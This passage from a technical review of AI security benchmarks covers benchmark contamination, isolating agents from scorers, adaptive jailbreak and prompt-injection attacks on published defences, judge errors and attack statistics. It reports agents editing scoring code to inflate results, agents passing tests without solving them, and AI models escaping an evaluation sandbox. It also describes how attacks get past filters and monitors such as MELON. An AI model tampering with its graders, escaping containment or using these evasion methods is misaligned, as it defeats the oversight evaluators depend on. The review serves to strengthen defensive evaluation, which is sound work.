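For 1,000 images in ten categories, that is 334 submissions. Rounding the score to a whole percentage raises the number to 499. A team can benefit with far fewer, because knowing some of the labels is enough to raise its score.

The risk is greater when there are few test cases with only two possible answers. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a contest to predict whether a language model that solves a mathematics problem would also solve altered versions of it. Submitted containers run offline on 30 private problems, which give about 240 yes-or-no test cases. A leaderboard shows the results in real time. By the same formula, 31 exact scores could in theory be enough to recover every answer. The organisers plan to limit the number of submissions, and how well this protects the answers depends heavily on the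 limit they set.

The 2018 challenge allowed one submission per track per day, or about 120 per track over its four months. It used new secret images for each major evaluation round and reserved 500 images for the final. TrojAI also limited how often teams could submit.

Keeping the test set secret doesn't stop every leak. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, identify five ways in which a model can benefit from earlier or improper access to information about a test:

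- The model trained on the test item itself.
- It trained on the source from which someone wrote the item.
- It trained on later information that reveals the answer.
- It trained on many items with the same pattern.
- It obtained the answer during the test.

A sequestered test set keeps developers from training on the test examples, but they may still know the kind of attack used to create them. For example, an evaluator might write secret jailbreak prompts from a well-known template. If a chatbot's developer has trained it to refuse that template, the chatbot will do well on the secret prompts even if it isn't robust to a new kind of attack.

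The categories are useful as a checklist, but people don't apply them consistently. When two outside coders applied Angulo and colleagues' scheme to 29 documents, their agreement on a typical question was 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### The 2017 and 2018 competitions

| | NIPS 2017 competition | 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge | TrojAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted programs | Attacks and defended classifiers | Attacks and defended classifiers | Backdoor detectors |
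| What the program learns from its target | Nothing | The final label, for up to 1,000 queries per image | Everything, since it receives the whole model |
| Secret test data | 5,000 images | 4,500 images, with 500 kept for the final | Trained models, about half of them with backdoors |
| Isolation | Docker containers on 100 cloud virtual machines | One model and one attack per subnetwork | Containers in virtual machines with the network off |

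The 2017 attackers couldn't query the defences, so they had to prepare their images on surrogate models. Kurakin and colleagues received 107 defences, 91 attacks that aimed for any wrong label and 65 that aimed for a chosen one. They ranked each defence $d$ by its average accuracy over the set of attacks $A$ and the $N$ test images, and later calculated its accuracy under the most damaging single attack:

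$$\text{average}=\frac{1}{|A|N}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[d(a(x_i))=y_i]\qquad \text{worst case}=\min_{a\in A}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[d(a(x_i))=y_i]$$

Here $a(x_i)$ is image $x_i$ after attack $a$, and $y_i$ is its true label.

| Defence | Rank by average | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
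| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Best of the organisers' baselines | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The winning defence, from a team called TSAIL, averaged 95.3% accuracy, but the most damaging attack reduced its accuracy to 11.8%. The published totals imply that 145 attacks counted towards the score, so leaving out that one would raise the average only to 95.9%. Many of the 145 were weak, including most of those that tried to force a chosen label. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy ranked 24th.

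Even the 11.8% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because it was calculated one attack at a time instead of from the worst result for each image.

The choice of images may also have raised the scores. Kurakin and colleagues collected new photographs, labelled them with an existing classifier and checked the labels by hand. If they discarded the photographs that the classifier had mislabelled, the test set would have contained fewer difficult images than a random collection.

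TSAIL's defence used a neural network to remove the adversarial changes before classification. Kurakin and colleagues note that such defences have failed against attackers who know about them, although they can work against attackers who don't. The 2017 evaluation isolated the attacks from the models, so the scores measure how well defences resist attackers who can't query the model and know nothing about its particular defence.

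Brendel and colleagues made the same criticism when they planned the 2018 challenge, arguing that general-purpose images made on surrogates are much easier to defend against than an attack fitted to one model. Attacks in the challenge could query each model and see its decision. They scored a model by the median size of the smallest successful change that any of the top five attacks found, so a weak attack couldn't improve a model's score.

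A limit of 1,000 queries was still strict. Ilyas and colleagues' label-only attack had needed a median of 2.7 million queries to force a chosen label on a larger photograph. Attacks also had only 900 seconds for ten images, and a model could take up to 40 milliseconds per query, so 10,000 queries could use up 400 seconds. A model that did well had resisted attacks with few queries and little time, but an attack with more of both might still have succeeded.

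The ban on memory excluded defences that detect suspicious series of queries. The rules also required a model to give the same answer whenever it was given the same image, which excluded defences that draw new random numbers for each input, such as the one that took second place in 2017. Real services can use both kinds of defence, but the challenge measured the robustness of the classifier alone.

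### When the attacker is an AI agent

Unlike a submitted attack program, which can't change after the test begins, an AI agent can read files, run commands and change its plan, and it may find tampering with the scorer easier than attacking the model. The evaluator often has to run code that the agent wrote, and this code can still affect the test environment after the agent has stopped. For example, an agent told to write an attack on the image classifier could include code that overwrites the file where the scorer records accuracy.

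In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured what different protections prevent. They gave agents three machine-learning tasks, such as classifying photographs, and asked them to improve a model's score. In one part of the experiment, a script tried to change the scoring code and to read the secret test data during training. Each figure below comes from 120 runs per language model, and the two models tested gave identical results.

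| Protection | Changed the score by tampering | Read the test data during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Scoring with a clean copy of the code, outside the agent's reach | 0% | 100% |
| No access to test data during training | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

Neither protection made up for the absence of the other, so an evaluator needs both.

In the other part, the agents received only an ordinary instruction to improve the score. They tried to change the scoring code in half of the runs but never tried to read the test data. None of their changes affected the score when the evaluator used a clean copy of the code. The rate was one half for both language models, and there were two agent designs, so one design may account for all the attempts. The models were also small and old, and a more capable agent might behave differently. Scoring with a clean copy made a typical run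 25% to 31% longer, partly because of the extra checks.

Making the test files read-only is a weaker protection, because the agent's code might still replace a tool that the tests use or falsify the report they produce. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, cite an experiment that moved the tests to a clean container and repeatedly strengthened them. The strongest attacker, which could read the tests, still succeeded in 63% of its attempts, because the agent's code ran in the same environment that determined the result.

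### Separating the agent from the scorer

Houlamy and colleagues built a system called SplitBench, which keeps the expected answers away from any environment that runs the agent's code. It grades a programming task in four steps:

1. The agent works in its own environment and then stops.
2. SplitBench copies the files that the agent changed, from an agreed set of folders, into a fresh environment.
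3. A program in that environment runs the agent's code on the test inputs and reports the outputs.
4. A separate grader, which holds the expected answers, checks the outputs and decides whether the agent passed.

In one task, the agent has to extend a small programming language so that `"abcdef"[::2]` returns every second letter. The test environment receives the expression, but the expected answer, "ace", is stored only in the grader. If the agent's code takes over the test environment and reports a pass, the report has no effect because the grader checks the output for "ace".

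Each test, or group of related tests, runs in a fresh environment. This prevents a problem that Houlamy and colleagues found in one task, where one test could replace the program that the next test would run. The agent can reach only the websites that the task allows, and the results go only to the evaluator.

The same arrangement would suit an agent that attacks an image classifier. The agent's program would alter the test photographs in a fresh environment. The grader, which holds the labels, would then check each altered photograph against the perturbation budget and send it to the classifier.

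Houlamy and colleagues used AI agents to convert 180 of 202 tasks from two public programming benchmarks. SplitBench and the original graders agreed on 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons. Then another AI agent tried to pass each task without solving it, once with only a description of SplitBench and once with the grading code as well. The percentages below are shares of completed attempts.

| | Description only | Grading code as well |
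|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed because the original tests were too weak | 14 | 33 |
| Passed using answers already public | 7 | 5 |
| Passed because of a mistake in converting the task | 1 | 1 |
| Passed by faking the required feature | 0 | 3 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench itself | 0 | 0 |

Most of the successful attempts exploited poor tests. One task asked for the number of tokens in a dataset, but the test only checked that the right number appeared somewhere in a file, so the agent wrote a file containing every number below ten million. Isolation can't fix a test like that. One of the conversion mistakes was a comment in the grading code that contained the answer, so anyone who publishes grading code should first check it for secrets.

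The absence of flaws in SplitBench is encouraging but limited evidence. The attacking agent had one attempt per task at each level of knowledge, and it was told not to try to escape its container or attack the network controls. Houlamy and colleagues report that SplitBench blocked all 429 prepared attacks, 230 of which the original graders had accepted. But this perfect score was guaranteed, because they included a converted task in the study only if it blocked the attacks prepared for it.

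Both studies leave out hardware side channels, so an evaluator who runs an agent and its scorer on the same processor or GPU has to test for those leaks separately.

### Feedback and network access for agents

SplitBench gives the agent no feedback, but an agent that searches for adversarial examples needs to see how the target responds. The evaluator can let the agent query the target through a gateway, within the query budget, and still hide the scorer's results.

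Some searches need the score as well. In *AgentDiscover*, Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an agent repeatedly improves a program. The scoring code never enters the agent's container. A server copies each program into a separate container, tests it there and returns its score with a short message. The system fetches any secret data before the agent has written anything and stores it where the agent can't access it. The agent still learns something from every score, so a final evaluation should use data that played no part in the search.

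Network access is harder to restrict, because an agent usually needs a connection to the language model that runs it. Farahbakhsh and colleagues remove the agent's web tools and tell it not to look up results online, but its container still has network access. Angulo and colleagues don't accept instructions as a control, because the evaluator would be relying on the system under test to obey them. Houlamy and colleagues pass requests to the language model through a relay, which by default blocks the provider's other services, such as web search and file storage.

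In July 2026, AI models undergoing a security evaluation broke out of their isolated environment and reached another company's systems. Evaluators therefore need to detect breaches as well as prevent them. Angulo and colleagues recommend reviewing the transcript of each run for signs that the agent found an answer instead of working it out. They also recommend monitoring the environment's boundary separately, because an agent that has escaped may have altered its own transcript. They suggest publishing the results of these checks with each score, because a benchmark's designers can't know what a model will do when someone else runs the test.

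### Access for outside evaluators

In the evaluations described so far, the evaluator controls the machine and outsiders submit programs. When an outside organization tests a company's unreleased chatbot, the company controls the machine. The company wants to keep its weights secret, and the evaluator wants to keep its test prompts secret so that the company can't train the chatbot to refuse those specific prompts.

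*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need to do more than query a model. With access to the weights, they can run stronger attacks, examine the model's internal calculations and fine-tune it to look for hidden abilities. Developers fear that wider access will lead to leaks. Reese and colleagues explain that insiders are particularly dangerous because they already have valid credentials and know the systems. An auditor with access to the weights is in much the same position.

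| Arrangement | What the evaluator can do | Main risk to the developer | Main risk to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site access | Potentially run any white-box test on the developer's machines | A visitor copies secrets or remembers them | The developer can watch the tests |
| Secure remote access | Whatever the interface allows | Stolen credentials, or secrets hidden in the results | The developer can record every prompt |
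| Enclave | Run an agreed program on the protected weights | Flaws in the hardware, or secrets hidden in the results | Whoever hosts the machine can attack it physically |

On-site access is the simplest way to allow white-box tests without letting the weights leave the building. The developer can search visitors' equipment and disconnect the test machine from the internet. But the evaluator has to use the developer's computers and follow its schedule, and has little chance of keeping its prompts secret from the developer.

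Remote access can include much more than black-box queries. In 2025, OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the full reasoning behind some of GPT-5's answers and background information about the model, but not its weights.

A developer's own safeguards can also prevent an outsider from completing a test. Houlamy and colleagues used a tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program that permits defensive security work, but the remaining safeguards still stopped 53 of their 360 attempts to cheat SplitBench. In a similar test of the original graders, safeguards intervened in 264 of 360 attempts, leaving too few uninterrupted attempts for a general conclusion. Counting the stopped attempts as failed attacks would have made the graders look much more secure than they were.

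Another form of remote access is to send a program to the model. In the contest proposed by Štefánik and colleagues, teams submit programs that can examine a language model's internal calculations, and the organisers run them offline on problems the teams never see. A developer could likewise run auditors' white-box attack where the weights are stored and return only the results.

The developer would have to limit the size of those results, because an auditor's program could hide the model's weights in them. A one-megabyte file can hold a million eight-bit weights, a small part of a model with 7 billion. The same file could hold a secret system prompt, so a size limit protects the weights much better than it protects short secrets. The developer could also find the test prompts by reading the auditor's program.

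An enclave, or a larger trusted execution environment, is meant to solve both problems. The developer loads the encrypted weights, the evaluator loads the encrypted tests, and attestation shows each side which software will run. But somebody with physical access to the machine may be able to forge the attestation. If the developer hosts the machine, the evaluator has to trust the developer not to forge it. If the evaluator hosts the machine, the developer has to trust the evaluator with the weights. They could use a third party's data centre, but then both would have to trust its staff.

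## What makes an attack benchmark credible

Weak attacks or a faulty scorer can make a benchmark's results misleading, even if evaluators isolate every program in the test. In a credible benchmark, evaluators fix the threat model, adapt the attacks to each defence, give them enough computing power and check that they work. They also use a valid scorer and comparable budgets, and their results are reproducible.

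### AutoAttack and RobustBench

RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* calls the most widely used standardized robustness benchmark, fixes the threat model for image classifiers. It assumes the attacker knows the model completely. Its main ranking uses the usual perturbation budgets of 8/255 for small photographs and 4/255 for ImageNet. Croce and colleagues run the standard test themselves instead of accepting model developers' figures.

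The standard test is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in order:

1. PGD with a step size that adjusts itself, using the ordinary loss.
2. The same method with a loss that stays the same if the classifier multiplies all its logits by a constant.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.
4. The Square Attack, which needs only scores.

AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), runs four attacks in sequence. Each attack runs only on the images where the earlier ones failed, so the final figure uses the worst result for each image. The paper found that some of the attacks fail badly on certain classifiers, but at least one of the four always worked well. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so a developer can't weaken it by choosing poor ones.

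RobustBench accepts only models that suit these attacks. It excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, use random numbers when they process an image, or solve an optimization problem for each input. Croce and colleagues argue that such designs usually make attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They acknowledge that the exclusions may bias the ranking, since randomness can improve robustness.

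AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks, gives every model the same serious test, whereas RobustML, an earlier list of defences, relied entirely on outsiders, who submitted attacks too rarely. But developers know the suite in advance and can keep changing a defence until all four attacks fail. RobustBench therefore flags results that look unreliable, invites adaptive attacks, and lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found next to the AutoAttack figure. For the top three models in 2021, the two figures differed by at most 0.06 percentage points. This is reassuring for those models, but all three used the same standard type of network, so it is weak evidence about unusual designs.

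### Attacks adapted to the defence

An adaptive attack starts after the defender has finished designing the defence. Athalye and colleagues add that if the defender then changes it, the attacker must be allowed to adapt again. They compare the final adaptive attack to a test set, which loses its value once a developer has tuned the system to it.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 image-classifier defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the defences' developers had tried adaptive attacks, which almost nobody did in 2017. The paper's attacks still reduced the accuracy of all 13 substantially, in most cases to that of a baseline model without the defence. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences to illustrate different ideas and reported every one they chose, so they didn't simply select the failures.

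They needed no new techniques. Many developers had reused an attack that was adaptive for some earlier defence without changing it to fit their own. Tramèr and colleagues instead read each paper and its code, guessed where the defence might be weak, and built the simplest attack that would test the guess. If it failed, they used what they had learned to build another. Their main recommendations are:

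- Attack the whole defence, including any step that cleans up the image.
- If a complicated defence depends on one or two components, concentrate on those.
- Choose a loss for which a higher value always means a stronger attack. With a poor choice, even a perfect search can end at an image that doesn't fool the classifier.
- If gradients don't work, try a black-box search.
- To get past a detector, pick a real photograph of another category and alter the image until the network's internal values match those of that photograph.

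One of the 13 defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. If two outputs are 5.00 and 4.99 and only one can be kept, a tiny change to the image can reverse their order, and the prediction may change abruptly. The defence masks gradients deliberately, so Tramèr and colleagues recommend trying other search methods.

Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences they studied. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, a claim that later work has tested.

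### *The Attacker Moves Second*

Researchers who built defences for chatbots repeated many of these mistakes. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al.) retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. They had typically tested them with a fixed list of old attacks, or with a general-purpose attack given little computing power.

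The defences fall into four groups:

- **Prompts.** Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so that the model can recognize it, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds an optimized prompt.
- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filters.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate detector.
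- **Secrets.** Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats failure as a sign of an injection. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON blames the untrusted text.

Nasr and colleagues define three levels of access: white-box, black-box with scores, and black-box with only the final output. They assume the attacker has plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much computation an attack would need. Each attack generates candidates, scores them, selects the best and uses them to update the search.

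The evaluation used four kinds of attack. The gradient attack, GCG, was used only against RPO. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model revised its prompt over five rounds, in 32 separate sessions for each test case, and training then reinforced whatever had scored well. In the search attack, one language model rewrote earlier attempts and another scored them from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries. In the human attack, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

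Eight of the 12 defences were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an assistant with access to services such as email, travel booking and team chat. The attacks are indirect prompt injections. The table gives the share of 80 scenarios in which the assistant carried out the attacker's task. "Fixed" refers to AgentDojo's standard attack text.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search | Ordinary tasks completed by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
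|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The eighth, MetaSecAlign, is itself a model. Its developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search attack reached 96%. On other benchmarks, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 98% of requests against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. It also always got past Data Sentinel, whose paper had reported almost no missed attacks.

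In the GPT-5 Mini columns, the fixed attack failed on every scenario even without a defence. A developer who tested only with that attack would have measured a 0% success rate with any defence, and couldn't have told whether the defence helped. Results from the search attack suggest that Spotlighting and PIGuard gave GPT-5 Mini some protection. But results varied a lot between runs and each scenario was run only once, so small differences between rows are weak evidence.

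Information about the defence also helped. Against MELON on a Llama model, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any details of the defence and in 95% with full details. MELON's second run has the agent summarize, and the search found instructions that took effect only when the agent wasn't summarizing.

People did even better as a group, with at least one competitor succeeding in each of 29 scenarios that both they and the search attack had attempted. The search attack succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the competitors, because hundreds of people could each make a fresh start. Only three competitors attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of those three succeeded in 75%, and the search attack beat the other two.

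Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank the defences, because they followed each defence's original evaluation where they could, so the benchmarks, goals and models differ. They also left out designs such as CaMeL, which plan the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text. Most of the chosen attacks would inevitably fail against such designs, though the designs also limit what the agent can do. The paper is strong evidence against the 12 defences' original evaluations, but it doesn't show that every kind of defence fails.

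### Later tests of the same idea

Later tests also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, though sometimes by a smaller margin. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed attack on each defence with the strongest adaptive one. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, which had looked good against fixed attacks. Most of the rates reported by Nasr and colleagues were much higher, but the models and attacks were different.

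Some defences outside the language model have held up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated attacker to extract secrets under nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter is better suited to blocking a known secret than an open-ended category such as harmful advice. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time against one defence that controls an agent's actions, but describes this result as preliminary, based on three runs and not peer reviewed.

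AI systems now help adapt attacks to specific defences. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, coding assistants read the code of three defences, found their hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote attacks tailored to them. This raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%.

*Claudini* (2026) had agents invent new attack algorithms instead of prompts. The agents started with 33 published methods and tested each new idea within a fixed amount of computation. Their best algorithm succeeded on 80% of 40 held-out requests against a safety filter from OpenAI, compared with 48% for the best published one. On the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, they reached 100%, compared with 82% for the best tuned published method. Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning known methods, and the agents did much worse without the initial 33.

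*Claudini* proposes this procedure as the minimum standard for testing defences. The MetaSecAlign result supports a narrower conclusion because the attack wasn't adaptive. The agents developed a stronger general-purpose algorithm on unrelated models and never studied the defence. *Claudini* also cites a benchmark of 75 image-classifier defences on which the best agents reached 21% success against real research code. Tramèr and colleagues' claim is therefore weaker than it was in 2020, but it isn't clearly wrong.

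### Enough computing power

An adaptive attack can still fail because the attacker is too weak or stops too early. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) varied both in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. Sixteen agents in eight teams searched for a prompt injection, sharing notes and their best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the attack aimed to get the target to make a harmless but irrelevant tool call, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a request about tutoring. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded.

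| Target | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 99% | 99% |

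Gemini 4 Argon looked fully resistant to the weaker attacker, but a third of the attacks succeeded when a better attacker used roughly twice as many queries. It was still by far the most robust target, so the weaker test ranked it correctly while overstating its security.

Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate against Gemini 4 Argon rose from 0% to 8% when it could read the target's reasoning as well as its actions. A threat model should therefore specify whether the attacker sees the target's reasoning.

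These rates don't describe Google's products as sold, because Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, switched off the separate defences around the Gemini models. The harmless goals also make the attacks more likely to succeed, since a model that would refuse to steal a file has no such reason to refuse to log a blood-pressure reading. The researchers chose these goals to test whether a model follows the right person's instructions, not whether it recognizes danger.

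### Checking that the attack works

An attack can also fail because of a bug. Suppose a program finds an adversarial example at step 30 but keeps searching and returns the image from step 40, which the classifier labels correctly. The evaluator would record a success for the defence.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) describes six ways in which gradient-based attacks fail, two of them previously unreported, and provides a measurement that automatically detects each one from the record of the attack's search. Like gradient masking, these failures make a model look more robust than it is.

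*AttackBench* (2024) compares more than 100 attack implementations, in over 800 configurations, on the same image classifiers. Only a few beat all their competitors, and implementation faults kept many from finding better solutions or from running at all. Before this benchmark, researchers had often claimed a new attack was the best after testing it with different settings or a different number of model evaluations than the attacks they compared it with.

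The simplest check is to run the attack on an undefended version of the target. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the defence doesn't show that the defence works, as with the fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini. An attack can also fail because the attacking model refuses to write it. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that safety-trained models sometimes refused to write injections. An evaluator who counted those refusals as failed attacks would be measuring the attacking model's safety training.

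### What counts as a success

Four benchmarks from 2024 illustrate the main ways to score attacks on language models. HarmBench uses a language model trained to decide whether a reply fulfils a harmful request. JailbreakBench gives a general-purpose language model written instructions for the same decision. StrongREJECT also measures how useful the reply is. A judge decides whether the chatbot refused, then rates the reply from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is:

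$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}-2}{8}$$

A reply that agrees to help but is nonsense scores 0, and a reply rated 5 and 3 scores 0.75. An average of these scores is not an attack success rate, so it isn't comparable with a HarmBench percentage.

For most of its tests, AgentDojo examines the simulated environment afterwards instead of relying on a judge, as Hofer and colleagues explain. For instance, it checks whether the assistant sent an email. This also catches assistants that claim to have done something they haven't.

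Language-model judges are easier to fool. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, their attacking model learned to repeat the target phrase many times, which raised its score without revealing anything about the defence, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that HarmBench's measured success rates fall as replies get longer, possibly because the judge's errors depend on length. They also cite a case in which two judges often mistook one safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful reply but rarely made this error with other models.

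Checks written in code also make errors. In the human competition, AgentDojo's automatic check sometimes failed, and people had to rule on appeals. Kurakin and colleagues compare the words in a tool call by counting letters and ignoring their order, so "listen" and "silent" would match perfectly. Their scoring can also be too strict, because it counts an attack as failed if the target makes the tool call the attacker wanted but gets one number wrong, even though the attacker has largely taken control.

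If the evaluator knows how often a judge errs, the success rate can be corrected. Let $\alpha$ be the true rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

$$\text{measured rate}=t\alpha+f(1-\alpha)\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \alpha=\frac{\text{measured rate}-f}{t-f}$$

Attacks on Chouldechova and colleagues' two chatbots had measured success rates of 46% and 60%, though the true rate for both was 50%. Those figures imply $t=0.76$ and $f=0.16$ for the first chatbot, and $t=0.90$ and $f=0.30$ for the second. The correction gives 50% for both. The evaluator has to estimate $t$ and $f$ separately for each target and attack method, by having people check a sample of the replies.

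False positives matter most when attacks rarely succeed. If 1% of attacks succeed and the judge has a true-positive rate of $t=0.9$ and a false-positive rate of $f=0.05$, the measured success rate is 5.9%, and most of the recorded successes are false positives.

The requests also need to be checked for whether they are actually harmful. One widely cited study used 160 requests presented as harmful, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the study's ten requests about political activities and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case.

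Frontier models have resisted AgentDojo's fixed attacks almost completely since autumn 2025, according to Kurakin and colleagues. Its scenarios remain useful for adaptive attacks. Jailbreak researchers still use HarmBench's requests, including in tests of RPO and Circuit Breakers. The requests in all three jailbreak benchmarks are public, so a developer may have trained a model on them.

### Repeated attempts

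If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p=1\%$, this rises to 63% after 100 attempts. In the human competition, 0.4% of submissions succeeded against one Gemini model with MELON. At that rate, 500 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of at least one success. A system can therefore have a low attack success rate per attempt and a high one per scenario.

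The average success rate of single attempts isn't enough to calculate how many requests will work at least once over repeated attempts. Suppose attackers try 100 harmful requests on two chatbots, and 1% of single attempts succeed on each. On the first chatbot, every request has a 1% chance of working each time. On the second, one request always works and the rest never do. After 100 attempts per request, about 63 requests will have worked at least once on the first chatbot, but only one on the second. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect in Llama 2 chatbots. As they increased the randomness of the responses, the success rate of single attempts stayed at about 20% over most of the range, but the share of requests that worked at least once in 49 attempts rose.

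Published rates can be hard to interpret without these details. Hofer and colleagues report that one attack on GPT-5 succeeded about 5% of the time, but 30% of the time with four independent attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, four attempts can succeed at most 20% of the time, so the two figures must come from different variants of the attack or different ways of counting.

When no attempt succeeds, the evaluator can still calculate an upper bound. The 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which $n$ independent failures would occur 5% of the time:

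$$(1-p)^n=0.05\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 attempts all fail, the upper bound on the attack's success rate is about 1%. At that rate, an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once.

### Why adaptive attempts break the calculation

The formulas assume that attempts are independent and that $p$ never changes. Neither assumption holds for an adaptive attacker, who learns from each failure. In Nasr and colleagues' attack on Data Sentinel, the early prompts all scored badly. The attacker then found a few that partly worked and quickly improved them until they succeeded. An evaluator who had stopped after 300 early failures would have calculated a bound of 1% shortly before the success rate began to rise.

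The same applies to the output filter that stopped 15,000 attacks. The formula gives a bound of 0.02%, but the attacker kept revising its strategy, so the attacks don't count as 15,000 independent trials.

One solution is to count each complete attack, started from scratch and given its whole query budget, as a single trial. If ten such attacks all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 26%, which is much less impressive but easier to defend. This bound still applies only to the same kind of attacker. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed on all 100 scenarios, which gives a bound of 3% for further scenarios of that kind, but Gemini 4 Argon succeeded on 13% with the same number of queries.

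Test cases can also affect one another. Kurakin and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon attack Gemini 3.8 Flash without any prepared strategies. Argon succeeded in 65% of scenarios when it started afresh each time, and in 95% when it could save strategies that had worked in earlier scenarios. Real attackers remember what worked, so the higher figure may be more realistic, but the 100 results behind it aren't independent. A benchmark has to specify whether it measures attackers that start afresh or attackers that reuse what worked before.

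### Comparable budgets and reproducible results

Published attack budgets vary widely. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives its attacker up to 10 rounds of feedback, Kurakin and colleagues allow 320 queries, and Nasr and colleagues' search allows 800. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li found that attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time on the attacker's first turn, before it had any feedback.

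A single success rate doesn't show how success varies with the number of queries, so evaluators should plot the rate against the number of queries and also report the computing power. *Claudini* instead fixes the amount of computation, which suits white-box attacks that never contact the target's server.

RobustBench makes its results fairly easy to reproduce. It had published more than 80 downloadable models by 2021, and anyone can run AutoAttack on them. Results on hosted chatbots are harder to reproduce because companies change or withdraw the chatbots. The attacks are also often secret. Nasr and colleagues trained their attacker from a closed model that had no safety training, and few outsiders could obtain that model.

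Kurakin and colleagues write that most researchers don't release adaptive attacks, for fear of misuse, so others can't run them on the next generation of models. The one reproducible public attack they found succeeded in 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, while their own attack succeeded in 6, using 25 queries per scenario. They also report that fewer than 1% of the attacks from a large human competition worked on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But those attacks were recorded and reused, so they had become another fixed set. Benchmark developers can release the scenarios, scoring code and query logs but give the attack only to vetted researchers, which would at least let others check the calculations.

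### What official documents require

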